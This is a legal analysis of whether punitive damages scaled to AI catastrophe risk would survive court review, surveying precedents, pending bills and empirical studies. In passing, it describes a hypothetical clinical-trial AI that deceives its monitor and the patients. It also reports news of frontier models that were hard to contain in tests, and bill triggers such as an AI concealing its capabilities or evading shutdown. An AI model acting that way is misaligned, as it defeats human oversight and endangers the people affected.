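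Courts can disagree about whether a developer knew of a danger, as another Florida case shows. *Tesla v. Banner* also arose from a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. According to InsideEVs' *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective*, the trial judge found "reasonable evidence" that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, knew the system was defective, and allowed the plaintiff to seek punitive damages. A Florida appeals court disagreed in 2025. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, it reasoned that Autopilot was state-of-the-art, met every industry and regulatory standard, and came with repeated warnings, so the plaintiff could not show that Tesla knew or should have known it was likely to cause death or serious injury. Requiring that death or serious injury be likely would defeat almost any claim based on a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

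Even if the plaintiffs won completely, their case would give little support to the 810 to 1 award. It would show that a jury can punish a company for knowingly releasing a dangerous automated system in a case tried under strict liability. But the ratio would still be in single digits, for a crash that killed one person and badly injured another.

### What AI developers knew

Lawsuits against chatbot companies contain more direct claims about AI developers' knowledge. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides or killings. Ramakrishnan reports that complaints in these cases allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time. Ramakrishnan finds these allegations unsurprising because punitive damages are likely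 to be larger the more egregious the conduct looks.

OpenAI denies that it was careless. In its answer to one of the lawsuits, *Raine v. OpenAI*, it said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. None of the chatbot lawsuits appears to have produced a punitive award yet. If true, the allegations would be good evidence of recklessness towards vulnerable users but much weaker evidence about the risk of a catastrophe, because a company can neglect users' mental health without having any reason to think its chatbot might escape human control.

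Developers could hardly deny knowing that AI might cause a catastrophe. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Under the law, these risks include a system acting without meaningful human oversight and doing what would be murder or theft if a person did it. But this general awareness does not prove that a company knew a particular system was dangerous.

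More specific evidence may now exist. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. If either company released one of these models without fixing the problem and it caused a near miss, the patients' lawyers would want the test results and the employees' testimony, which together could show that the company knew of a serious danger and released the model anyway.

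The news report alone would not prove that, so a court would need documents or witnesses. The employees may also disagree about how serious the danger is. Axios reports that some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. In California, where many of the chatbot lawsuits began, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from a corporation must also show that an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or approved the wrongdoing, so an engineer's private fears would not be enough.

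Concerns that employees raised in November 2026 are weak evidence of what a company knew when it released an earlier model. If the company responds by holding a model back, the same concerns become evidence of care. Anthropic told Axios that it may slow down or hold back, but also that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Lawyers could quote that second statement against Anthropic if an unreleased model caused harm.

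## Would a statute authorising the awards make them easier to uphold?

Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt catastrophe-scaled awards. A statute would remove the obstacles in state tort law. Developers could also learn from it what they might owe, which bears on fair notice. It could also lead judges to defer to the legislature's choice of penalty under the third guidepost, which compares the award with penalties for similar conduct.

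How much a statute would help with notice and deference depends on how it is drafted. Appeals courts have upheld ratios above 100,000 to 1 under a federal statute that caps the award in dollars. Weil's formula has no cap, and its largest input is a probability that experts dispute.

### Changing state tort law

Tort law is mostly state law, so a state legislature can change it and the state's judges must apply the change. One statute could let juries award punitive damages without proof of recklessness, require them to count risks that never led to harm, and require them to value a death by what the life was worth to the person who lost it. The statute could also limit these rules to advanced AI.

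The drafters would also have to deal with existing caps. Florida usually limits punitive damages to three times compensation, which would hold the patients to $300 million if they sued there. Its legislature would have to exempt catastrophe-scaled awards from that limit. Congress could act for the whole country. Arnold (2023) told senators that courts, which deal only with the cases in front of them, may be slow to respond to AI, and that this gave Congress an opportunity.

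Under such a statute, a state judge could no longer throw out an $81 billion award on the ground that the developer had not been reckless. The developer could still object that the amount violates due process.

### Warning developers in advance

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that a legislature can make strict liability and punitive damages clear long before the first injury, whereas courts "have no means of credibly announcing their policies in advance." His concern is deterrence. If AI capabilities advance very quickly, courts will not decide early lawsuits in time to change what developers expect to pay.

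The argument also helps with part of the objection in *Gore*, where the Supreme Court found that no state's statutes gave BMW's distributor fair notice that a first violation, or even its first 14, could bring a penalty in the millions. A developer that released a system after a state had enacted Weil's formula could hardly claim surprise that it owed something for the risk of catastrophe.

A developer could still object to the amount, because *Gore* requires notice of how severe the penalty may be. Many laws give a rule instead of a sum. For example, a company that fixes prices knows it will owe three times its customers' losses. It may not know what those losses are, but both sides can work out the overcharges from sales records. Estimates of the extinction risk, by contrast, range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, so the developer in the worked example would know only that the award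 might fall between $9 billion and $801 billion.

A statute also gives notice only for conduct that comes after it. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a new federal right to damages did not cover workplace harassment from before Congress created the right. The Court added that imposing punitive damages retroactively "would raise a serious constitutional question."

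Two recent proposals would apply retroactively. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a product-liability bill pending in the U.S. Senate, would cover any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier conduct. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures written by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would cover new harm from models already on the market. Neither creates punitive damages, and legislatures have more freedom to change compensation retroactively than punishment. But if a statute scaling punitive damages to catastrophe risk copied those clauses, plaintiffs could not argue that it had given developers notice of the possible awards for any system released before it passed.

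### Deference and comparable penalties

Under *Gore*, reviewing courts must give "substantial deference" to "legislative judgments concerning appropriate sanctions for the conduct at issue." This guidepost currently weakens the patients' case. California's law on catastrophic AI risk sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, and an $81 billion award would be 81,000 times that. The $2 million award against BMW was only 1,000 times Alabama's maximum penalty.

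A legislature could give courts a better comparison, but authorising the punitive award might not be enough. The developer would point out that under the guidepost a court is supposed to compare the award with some other penalty, not with itself. The patients would be in a stronger position if the statute also let the state's attorney general seek a civil penalty on the same scale.

A modest civil penalty could make the awards harder to uphold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model state bill, would let an attorney general seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap where the harm involves critical infrastructure. If a court treated the whole clinical trial as one violation, the award would be 16,200 times the penalty. If it counted each patient separately, the award would still be about 16 times the total penalty.

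Congress is considering larger penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most advanced models, and would penalise violations by up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*. Even at the maximum rate, a developer would have to break that law for about eleven years to owe $81 billion. A judge who deferred to either legislature would therefore have a reason to cut the award.

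### *Arizona v. ASARCO*

The best precedent for a statute is a sexual harassment case against ASARCO. Angela Aguilar worked at the company's copper mine in Arizona, which had few facilities for women. ASARCO gave her a portable toilet, and pornographic graffiti about her soon appeared in it. She complained about the graffiti and about how men at the mine treated her. A federal jury found ASARCO liable for harassment but rejected her claims that it had retaliated against her and forced her out.

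The jury awarded her $868,750 in punitive damages, no compensatory damages, and $1 in nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a violated right without a proven loss. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $300,000, the most that federal employment law allows against a company with more than 500 workers. That still left a ratio of 300,000 to 1. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reduced the award to $125,000. In 2014 a larger panel of the same court reheard the case *en banc* and restored the full $300,000.

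The *en banc* court thought the usual ratio test fitted the case badly. *Gore* and *State Farm* dealt with common-law claims, in which juries had few limits. Here Congress had described the forbidden conduct, required proof of malice or reckless indifference to the worker's federal rights, and set a dollar limit that rises with the size of the employer. The court treated those choices as a better guide to a fair amount than a multiple of $1. The ratio is also a strange measure under this cap, which covers punitive damages and most compensation together. A worker who wins less compensation has more room under the cap for punitive damages, so the ratio rises even though the employer pays the same total.

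The Fifth Circuit had reached a similar result in *Abner v. Kansas City Southern Railroad* (2008), a racial harassment case in which each winning worker received $1 in nominal damages and $125,000 in punitive damages. The court reasoned that Congress had in effect decided what proportion was tolerable, so the guideposts would matter only if the cap itself violated due process.

These ratios are far above 810 to 1, but their denominator is $1. In dollars, the patients' award would be 270,000 times Aguilar's. Both courts also relied on the cap together with the demanding standard of fault, and Weil's statute would have neither.

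The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Ramirez v. TransUnion* (2020) shows how much a cap matters. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked thousands of people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers because their names resembled names on the list. The federal credit-reporting statute authorises punitive damages for wilful violations but sets no maximum. The jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1. The court applied the ordinary guideposts and cut the punitive damages to four times the statutory damages. The Supreme Court later reversed on a separate issue, whether most of these people had suffered an injury that allowed them to sue.

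Congress had authorised punitive damages in both cases, yet the court accepted a ratio of 300,000 to 1 in *ASARCO* and rejected 6.5 to 1 in *Ramirez*. Weil's statute would give jurors more direction than the credit-reporting law in *Ramirez* because it would specify what to calculate. But without a maximum, it looks more like that law than the one in *ASARCO*, which capped the award.

### Damages that a statute fixes

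A legislature could avoid the label of punitive damages by fixing a sum that each victim can recover. Courts usually review such statutory damages under an older and more lenient test, from *St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919). Arkansas had set maximum railway fares and made any railway that exceeded them pay the passenger between $50 and $300. A railway overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each, and each passenger recovered a penalty of $75, about 114 times the loss.

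The Supreme Court upheld the penalties. It held that a fixed penalty violates due process only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable." It also held that the sum need not match the passenger's loss. Because the penalty punished a breach of public law, the legislature could "adjust its amount to the public wrong rather than the private injury", just as if the money were going to the state.

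That sentence may be the most useful one in the case law for defending a catastrophe-scaled award, which makes a company pay private plaintiffs for a danger to the public. It is hard to reconcile with *Philip Morris v. Williams*, where the Court forbade juries to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish sums fixed by a legislature from sums chosen by a jury. The *Philip Morris* majority worried that jurors would guess at the injuries of absent victims, which they don't need to do if a statute has already fixed the amount.

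Lower courts still use the 1919 test. In *Capitol Records v. Thomas-Rasset* (2012), the Eighth Circuit approved $222,000 in copyright damages against a woman who had shared 24 songs online, or $9,250 a song. Congress had set a range of $750 to $150,000 for each work that a person wilfully copies. The court declined to apply the *Gore* guideposts, partly because the statute gives notice of the amount and partly because Congress created these damages for cases where the actual loss is hard to measure.

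Even the lenient test has limits, one of which could help a careful developer. In *Southwestern Telegraph & Telephone v. Danaher* (1915), a telephone company had refused service to a subscriber who was behind on her payments, under a rule it reasonably believed to be lawful. An Arkansas statute imposed a penalty of $100 a day, which came to $6,300. The Supreme Court struck the penalty down, noting that the company had not intended any wrong, departed from a known standard or acted recklessly. A developer that had followed every established safety practice could make the same argument against Weil's strict liability.

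Fixed sums can also add up to an unreasonable total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a seller of weight-loss products had made 1,850,440 unlawful robocalls. At the statutory minimum of $500 a call, it owed $925,220,000. The Ninth Circuit did not question the $500, but held that the total might violate the 1919 test. It told the trial judge to reconsider the award in light of factors such as its size, how much the company was to blame and the awards in similar cases. The court expected only extraordinary awards to fail.

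Weil's formula is less exposed to this problem in one way, because more victims do not increase what the developer owes. But his total would be about 88 times the one in *Wakefield*, and the legislature would not have set a dollar amount for any part of it.

### Drafting choices

The cases suggest several ways to improve a statute's chances. One is to define the trigger, so that developers know which incidents count. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, lists examples from the AI Kill Switch Act: an AI system that conceals its capabilities or evades an order to shut down, a loss of control, and conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. For a near miss, triggers based on behaviour are more useful than those based on deaths or dollars, because the aim is to charge the developer before the large harm occurs. The clinical-trial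 system, which deceived the system monitoring it, would probably meet a trigger for concealment, while an ordinary dosing error would not.

A statute that set out a schedule of amounts would give companies better notice of what they might owe than one that only said when punitive damages apply. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses such a schedule for hazardous waste. Its officials grade a violation's potential for harm as major, moderate or minor, grade how far the company departed from the rules, and look up the penalty on a grid, within a daily maximum set by Congress. An AI statute could use a similar grid, and Hanson's list of eight conditions would be close to one if a legislature filled in his multipliers.

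However, the amounts most likely to survive review are far below the expected cost of the catastrophe. The table applies several possible rules to the worked example. For the rules that count only some people, it assumes that a catastrophe would kill the same share of the population everywhere.

| Rule in the statute | Total punitive damages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's formula, counting everyone on Earth | $81 billion | 810 to 1 |
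| $5 million for each patient | $5 billion | 50 to 1 |
| Weil's formula, counting only US residents | $3.4 billion | 34 to 1 |
| Weil's formula, counting only Californians | $395 million | 4 to 1 |
| $300,000 for each patient, the cap in *ASARCO* | $300 million | 3 to 1 |

The rows that count only some people matter because the Court in *Gore* tied a state's power to punish to its interest in protecting its own consumers and economy. The Court acknowledged that Congress, unlike a single state, could adopt a policy for the entire nation. California might defend a broader count if the developer had trained and released the system there. A state whose only link to the case was that some patients lived there would have more difficulty. Counting only Californians brings the ratio within single digits, but the developer then pays about half of 1 percent of the expected cost. The award would still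 punish it for endangering people outside the lawsuit, unless the 1919 case gives legislatures more freedom than *Philip Morris* gives juries.

A legislature that wanted to keep the full formula could prescribe how to estimate the risk. Justice Breyer's separate opinion in *Gore*, which two other justices joined, gives this approach some support. He objected that Alabama law barely constrained jurors and that the state had no statute sorting awards into classes with limits. He added that an economic theory, such as making wrongdoers as a group pay the total cost of the harm they cause, might have constrained awards if the Alabama courts had applied one. Weil's formula is a theory of that kind, and enacting it would commit a state's courts to applying it. But Breyer was writing about harm that had already happened, which a court can at least try to add up.

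Draft legislation already contains some of the provisions that official risk estimates would need. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft House bill, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, includes definitions of catastrophic risk and of independent verification organisations. A statute could have such an organisation estimate a system's risk before release and make that estimate binding at trial. The Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill would require developers to keep test results and incident reports for six years, and would let a court infer that any missing records were unfavourable to the developer. These rules would also weaken developers' incentive to avoid learning about dangers.

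A binding figure would largely solve the notice problem, because the developer would know N on the day it released the system. But the figure could still be inaccurate, and developers would look for lenient verifiers. And if a legislature trusted the estimate enough to take $81 billion based on it, it could charge for the risk at release instead of waiting for a near miss.

Requiring recklessness would make the statute more like those in *ASARCO* and *Abner*, and would also answer *Danaher*. Weil would resist this change more than any other.

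### Why no legislature can waive the limit

A statute authorising the awards would still have to satisfy due process, whatever the legislature declared. The Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause binds the states, and a similar clause in the Fifth Amendment binds Congress. In *Cooper Industries*, the Supreme Court accepted that legislatures have broad discretion to authorise and limit punitive damages, but held that the Constitution sets an outer boundary on that discretion. In *Danaher*, the Court enforced such a boundary against a penalty whose exact amount the legislature had set.

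The courts in *ASARCO* and *Abner* deferred to Congress's $300,000 cap on employment awards because it was modest enough to satisfy due process. If Congress raised that cap to $81 billion, a judge following *Abner* would have to ask whether the new cap was constitutional, and the developer's lawyers would make all the arguments about ratio and blame at that stage.

### Bills before Congress and the states

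No pending bill appears to authorise a catastrophe-scaled award. The newest liability proposal is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents (systems that act on their own) cause harm. It is unclear whether the draft provides for punitive damages. If it only makes suing easier, the patients would have a better chance of collecting their $100 million in compensation, but any award above that would face the same limits. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch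 Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Senators from both parties are pushing for liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators called on September 30 for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents.

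A bill about hacking might not cover a system that deceives patients. Its criminal penalties would also give only limited support to an award under the third guidepost. In *State Farm*, the Court accepted that a criminal penalty shows how seriously a state regards the conduct, but said it had "less utility" for setting the dollar amount of a civil award. It is again unclear whether the bill allows punitive damages.

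Hawley had already joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in sponsoring the US Senate's AI LEAD Act. It would let injured people sue a developer in federal court for negligence, inadequate warnings, breach of warranty or a defective product, with no need to prove negligence in a defective-product claim. The bill lists the available remedies and does not mention punitive damages. Individuals could obtain "damages, restitution, or other compensation", which a developer would read as covering only their losses. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and the bill sets no amount for them, so it would give a court applying the third guidepost almost nothing to compare with a punitive award. However, the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict and would let states enact stronger protections, so a state might add its own catastrophe-scaled award.

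Neither of the Future of Life Institute's model state bills provides for punitive damages, though both leave a state's existing remedies in place. The catastrophic-harm bill would hold frontier developers strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, substantial physical injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The 1,000 patients would probably meet the injury threshold, so they could recover compensation without proving that the developer was careless. But the bill makes developers pay only for harm that has happened, and it would not cover a near miss that injured 400 people, no matter how close it came to killing everyone.

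The White House has been moving towards liability. On October 1, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with the administration and much of his party. Nine days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, and that experts doubted whether existing US law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected the policy to cause disputes over who pays. The White House's support for lawsuits in general does not imply that it supports awards of hundreds of times the harm.

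### Federal preemption

Congress could also preempt a state statute, overriding it with federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would block state laws on AI development for three years. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large frontier developers would instead have to publish and follow plans to address catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties and injunctions. The three-year block could override a new state statute that scales damages to the risks of developing AI. It could also affect an ordinary lawsuit by the patients if it extends to common-law claims.

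Senate negotiators are also considering a bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe releases (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They had published no text by mid-September. If the final bill left a private right to sue in place, the design duty could help plaintiffs prove fault, but overriding state law might also remove the only statute that authorised a larger award.

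Other drafts would leave states more authority. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Trump America AI Act discussion draft, says the draft would preempt certain state AI rules but allow states to give greater protection. The RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, is narrower. It would protect some developers from state claims over errors that arise when a professional uses their product, with exceptions for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use. In the clinical-trial example, the developer might argue that the doctors were using its product, and the patients would answer that deceiving people into a trial is not part of a doctor's work.

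Weil told Filan that judges sometimes read a federal regulatory scheme as displacing tort law even where Congress never said so. He wants any new scheme to include a savings clause, a provision stating that the scheme does not displace tort law. Congress has time to add one. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

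## What would a reviewing court do with such an award?

No court appears to have reviewed an award scaled to catastrophe risk. If a jury gave the 1,000 patients $81 billion in punitive damages under ordinary state tort law, judges would probably cut the sum to between $100 million and $900 million, one to nine times the patients' compensation. They might instead order a new trial under *Philip Morris v. Williams*, because the jury had counted risks to people outside the lawsuit.

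Weil told Filan that juries have wide discretion over damages and that judges overturn their findings only when no reasonable jury could have reached them. That deference might protect the jury's estimate of the risk, but it would not protect the award itself, because *Cooper Industries* requires appellate judges to decide for themselves whether punitive damages are excessive.

### What the critics and Weil expect

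Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls Weil's proposal an unprecedented use of punitive damages that may violate due process and would require a major change across all of tort law. He doubts that courts will find many small harms closely correlated with a catastrophe. Where they do, he expects them to estimate the correlation ad hoc, with widely varying results and without much of the relevant information. A developer would then get only an indirect and noisy signal about which risks to reduce, and might decide that "powerful legal teams" are a safer investment than safety measures.

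Trout cites Weil's own paper for his constitutional doubt, so that doubt is not independent evidence of how judges will rule. His prediction that estimates will be erratic is more informative, because unpredictable awards were the *Exxon* majority's main concern.

Other critics doubt that lawsuits can control very large risks, whatever courts do about ratios. According to Weil, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act, partly because it cannot adequately address very large harms and develops too slowly. In a 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey point out that a company's liability cannot exceed its assets and that courts in different states may treat the same conduct differently (key findings reprinted by barnoldlaw, 2024, in *AI Liability*).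 These are reasons not to rely on lawsuits, not predictions of how an appeals court would treat a particular verdict.

Weil is nearly as doubtful about the courts as Trout is. He told Filan that state courts would first have to stop requiring recklessness, and the U.S. Supreme Court would then have to accept that developers had adequate notice. Without legislation, he thought this "pretty unlikely". He guessed that judges had not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's method because many people think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and because courts mostly follow precedent until something makes them reconsider. AI might make them do so. He still thinks lawyers should make the argument, because acceptance by even one state would be valuable and a defeat might prompt legislators to act.

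### What happened to awards after *State Farm*

Much of the research on very large punitive awards comes from the economist W. Kip Viscusi and his co-authors. *The Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* (Viscusi 2004) collects 64 awards of at least $100 million and estimates that the ratio limits in *State Farm* would affect more than 90 percent of them. Before *State Farm*, defendants usually appealed such awards, but courts seldom reversed them.

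Viscusi and McMichael (2014), in *Shifting the Fat‐Tailed Distribution of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards*, tested whether *State Farm* had affected the largest awards. Blockbuster awards have a fat tail, meaning that extremely large ones occur more often than a normal distribution would predict. They found that *State Farm* thinned this tail. It made blockbuster awards smaller, especially in the upper half of the distribution, and less likely to exceed a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

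A year earlier, McMichael (2013) had looked across the full range of punitive awards and found that *State Farm* had not reduced their size and might even have been followed by an increase. The two findings are compatible if the decision had little effect on ordinary awards and mainly restrained the largest ones, which would include an $81 billion award.

The restraint may also have weakened over time. McMichael and Viscusi (2022), in *Bringing Predictability to the Chaos of Punitive Damages*, counted 167 awards above $100 million since 1980, at least 89 of them after *State Farm*. They concluded that predictability may have improved slightly after the Supreme Court's decisions of 2003 to 2008 but had since worsened. They found the size of a blockbuster award about as predictable as the number of deaths in a catastrophic flood.

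But a count of verdicts does not reveal what defendants pay. McMichael and Viscusi's examples include $450 million that a California jury awarded over defective surgical gowns, a judgment that an appeals court later vacated. Studies of judges' decisions are more useful for predicting what would happen to the patients' award:

- Rapoport Law (2023), a law firm, tabulated a sample of the more than forty opinions that courts published in roughly the first year after *State Farm*. After review, more than half of the awards had ratios in or near single digits.
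- Hines and Hines (2015), in *Constitutional Constraints on Punitive Damages*, examined 507 reported decisions from a ten-year period. Judges across the country reviewed awards in much the same way, but it was less clear that their review had made the awards more consistent.

Reviewing courts therefore often, but not always, end up near a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. The Institute for Legal Reform (2023), part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complains that many awards remain far too large even after judicial review. It speaks for the companies that pay such awards, so its view of what is too large is not neutral.

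The 1 to 1 limit for cases with substantial compensation is less firmly established than the single-digit range. Hines and Hines reported, in a passage the Pennsylvania Supreme Court later quoted, that most courts do not expressly consider whether compensation is substantial.

### Verdicts in the billions

The closest match in size to the patients' award is probably the $28 billion that a California jury imposed on Philip Morris in 2002, which Colby used as an example. According to the survey of cases in *The Bert Co. v. Turk* (Donohue, 2023), a California appeals court upheld a much smaller award of $13.8 million in that case in 2011 because the company's conduct was extremely reprehensible. That was about 16 times the smoker's $850,000 in compensation, well above a single-digit ratio, but only about a two-thousandth of the jury's award.

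Other courts have made similar cuts:

- A jury awarded $9 billion in punitive damages after hearing that a drug company had hidden a medicine's cancer risks for twelve years. According to Zubrzycki, the federal trial judge felt compelled by the Supreme Court's due-process decisions to reduce this to $37 million.
- In *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists*, a case about threats against abortion providers, the jury awarded $526,336 in compensation and $108.5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of about 206 to 1. The Ninth Circuit allowed 9 to 1, or roughly $4.7 million, although it described one defendant's conduct as particularly reprehensible.
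- In *Anderson v. Monsanto*, a lawsuit over the weedkiller Roundup, a Missouri judge cut a ratio of about 25 to 1 to 9 to 1.

*Planned Parenthood* especially weakens the patients' case. If a 9 to 1 ratio was enough punishment for deliberate threats, a court would need an unusual reason to allow 810 to 1 against a developer that was only reckless.

However, judges sometimes approve very large punitive damages if the compensation is also large. In *Ingham v. Johnson & Johnson*, 22 plaintiffs blamed the company's talcum powder for ovarian cancer. A Missouri jury awarded each of them $25 million in compensation, a total of $550 million, and added $4.14 billion in punitive damages against Johnson & Johnson and a subsidiary. The state appeals court dismissed some claims because Missouri lacked jurisdiction over them, and reduced the punitive damages in proportion. That left about $1.6 billion in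 punitive damages, roughly three times the remaining compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021.

The punitive damages upheld in *Ingham* exceed the $900 million that the patients would receive if punitive damages were limited to nine times compensation. If a jury valued each patient's injuries at $25 million instead of $100,000, their compensation would be $25 billion, and an $81 billion punitive award would be only about three times that. The patients' lawyers might gain more by proving larger injuries than by defending a larger ratio. But few side effects are as serious as the cancer in *Ingham*, and a judge who thought the compensation excessive could reduce it too.

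*Williams* is still the best example of a high ratio that survived, where the widow kept punitive damages of about 97 times her compensation. The case suggests that a determined state court can preserve a large award if it has a separate ground in state law and the Supreme Court lets the ruling stand. But even a 97-to-1 ratio would give the patients only $9.7 billion.

### Counting each defendant separately

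The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Bert v. Turk* is one of the more favourable recent ones for plaintiffs. A banking group had secretly worked with Matthew Turk, a senior employee of Northwest, a rival insurance broker, to lure away Northwest's staff and clients and then buy what was left at a steep discount. The jury awarded no more than $250,000 in compensation on any claim, but ordered Turk and three companies in the group to pay a total of $2.8 million in punitive damages.

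The defendants added together the punitive awards against them and calculated a punitive-to-compensatory ratio of 11.2 to 1. The court instead compared each defendant's punitive award with the compensation that defendant owed, which gave ratios between 1.8 to 1 and 6 to 1. Donohue, writing for the majority, reasoned that jurors judge each defendant's blame separately and that due process protects each defendant individually.

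This could matter in an AI case with several defendants. Weil told Filan that injured people might be able to sue the company that built a model, another that adapted it and a third that sold or deployed it. In many states, each could owe the full compensation, although the plaintiffs could collect it only once. If three companies each owed the patients' $100 million and a court allowed a 9-to-1 ratio against each, punitive damages would total $2.7 billion. Reaching $81 billion would take 90 companies, each blameworthy enough for the maximum, and the developer would still pay no more than $900 million in punitive damages.

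The defendants in *Bert* also argued that any ratio above 9 to 1 is presumptively unconstitutional when compensation is substantial. Donohue disagreed, writing that a ratio far above single digits "may trigger judicial suspicion, not a presumption of unconstitutionality." She added that no fixed dollar amount makes compensation substantial. The Eleventh Circuit, which is now considering Tesla's appeal in *Benavides*, had called $250,000 substantial in 2020, while a California court had called $850,000 a small amount of economic damages.

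The court's treatment of potential harm would help the patients less. A lower court had used Northwest's $9.4 million annual revenue as the harm the scheme might have caused. Donohue was sceptical because revenue ignores the costs of doing business, and preferred a $5.3 million figure based on the banking group's own projections. She treated potential harm as one sign of whether the punishment was proportionate, rather than simply adding it to compensation and recalculating the ratio, and she stressed that the defendants had intended the harm. The nearest equivalent to those projections in an AI case would be the developer's own risk estimate, but the developer, unlike these defendants, would not have intended the harm.

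According to the Federalist Society's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Embraces Per Defendant Basis for Calculating Punitive to Compensatory Damages Ratio*, two of the justices would have left other ways of calculating the ratio open for cases with different facts. Justice Wecht wrote a long concurrence criticising the U.S. Supreme Court's case law. In *Bert Co. v. Turk* (2023), the Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported the defendants, called the ruling a setback and said it deepened a split among courts over how to calculate the ratio.

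### Has constitutional review receded?

Defenders of large awards can point out that the U.S. Supreme Court has shown little interest in the subject since *Exxon*. Sharkey calls *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell* (2003) the "high water mark" of constitutional review for excessive punitive damages. *The End Of An Era* (2011), in the *Florida Law Review*, declared the Court's involvement "finally over", and Zubrzycki welcomed the justices' reluctance to return to it.

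The Court's silence does little to protect an 810 to 1 award, since lower courts must still apply the guideposts. Sharkey herself complains that these courts rely too heavily on ratios. She also argues that comparing punitive damages to criminal sentences has led judges to focus on what the defendant deserves and neglect the deterrence of widespread harm. A court that accepted her argument would be more sympathetic to Weil's reasoning, but it would still have to extend that reasoning to harm that never happened.

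The award's size would also give the justices more reason to hear this case than most. Del Rossi and Viscusi (2009), in *The Changing Landscape of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards*, counted 100 blockbuster awards by the end of 2008, averaging $3.0 billion. The patients' award would be 27 times that average.

More radically, the Supreme Court could abandon due-process review of punitive damages altogether. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, the majority said that rights missing from the Constitution's text must be deeply rooted in the nation's history to be protected. Hines (2024), in *Should the Recent Timbs and Dobbs Decisions Revive Interest in the Excessive Fines Clause*, argues that a defendant's right to avoid excessive punitive damages looks vulnerable under that test. Justice Thomas, who has long denied that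 the Constitution limits the size of these awards, urged the Court in his *Dobbs* concurrence to reconsider similar due-process precedents.

Hines would replace the due-process limit with one based on the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. The Court refused to apply that ban to private lawsuits in 1989, but applied it to some civil forfeitures in 1993 and extended it to the states in 2019. The main obstacle is that punitive damages go to a private plaintiff, while a fine normally goes to the government. Hines expects much of the existing case law to carry over.

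The change might modestly help the patients, because courts in excessive-fines cases compare the payment with the gravity of the offence, and endangering billions of people is grave even if the plaintiffs' own injuries are limited. But a careful developer could answer that it had committed no serious offence.

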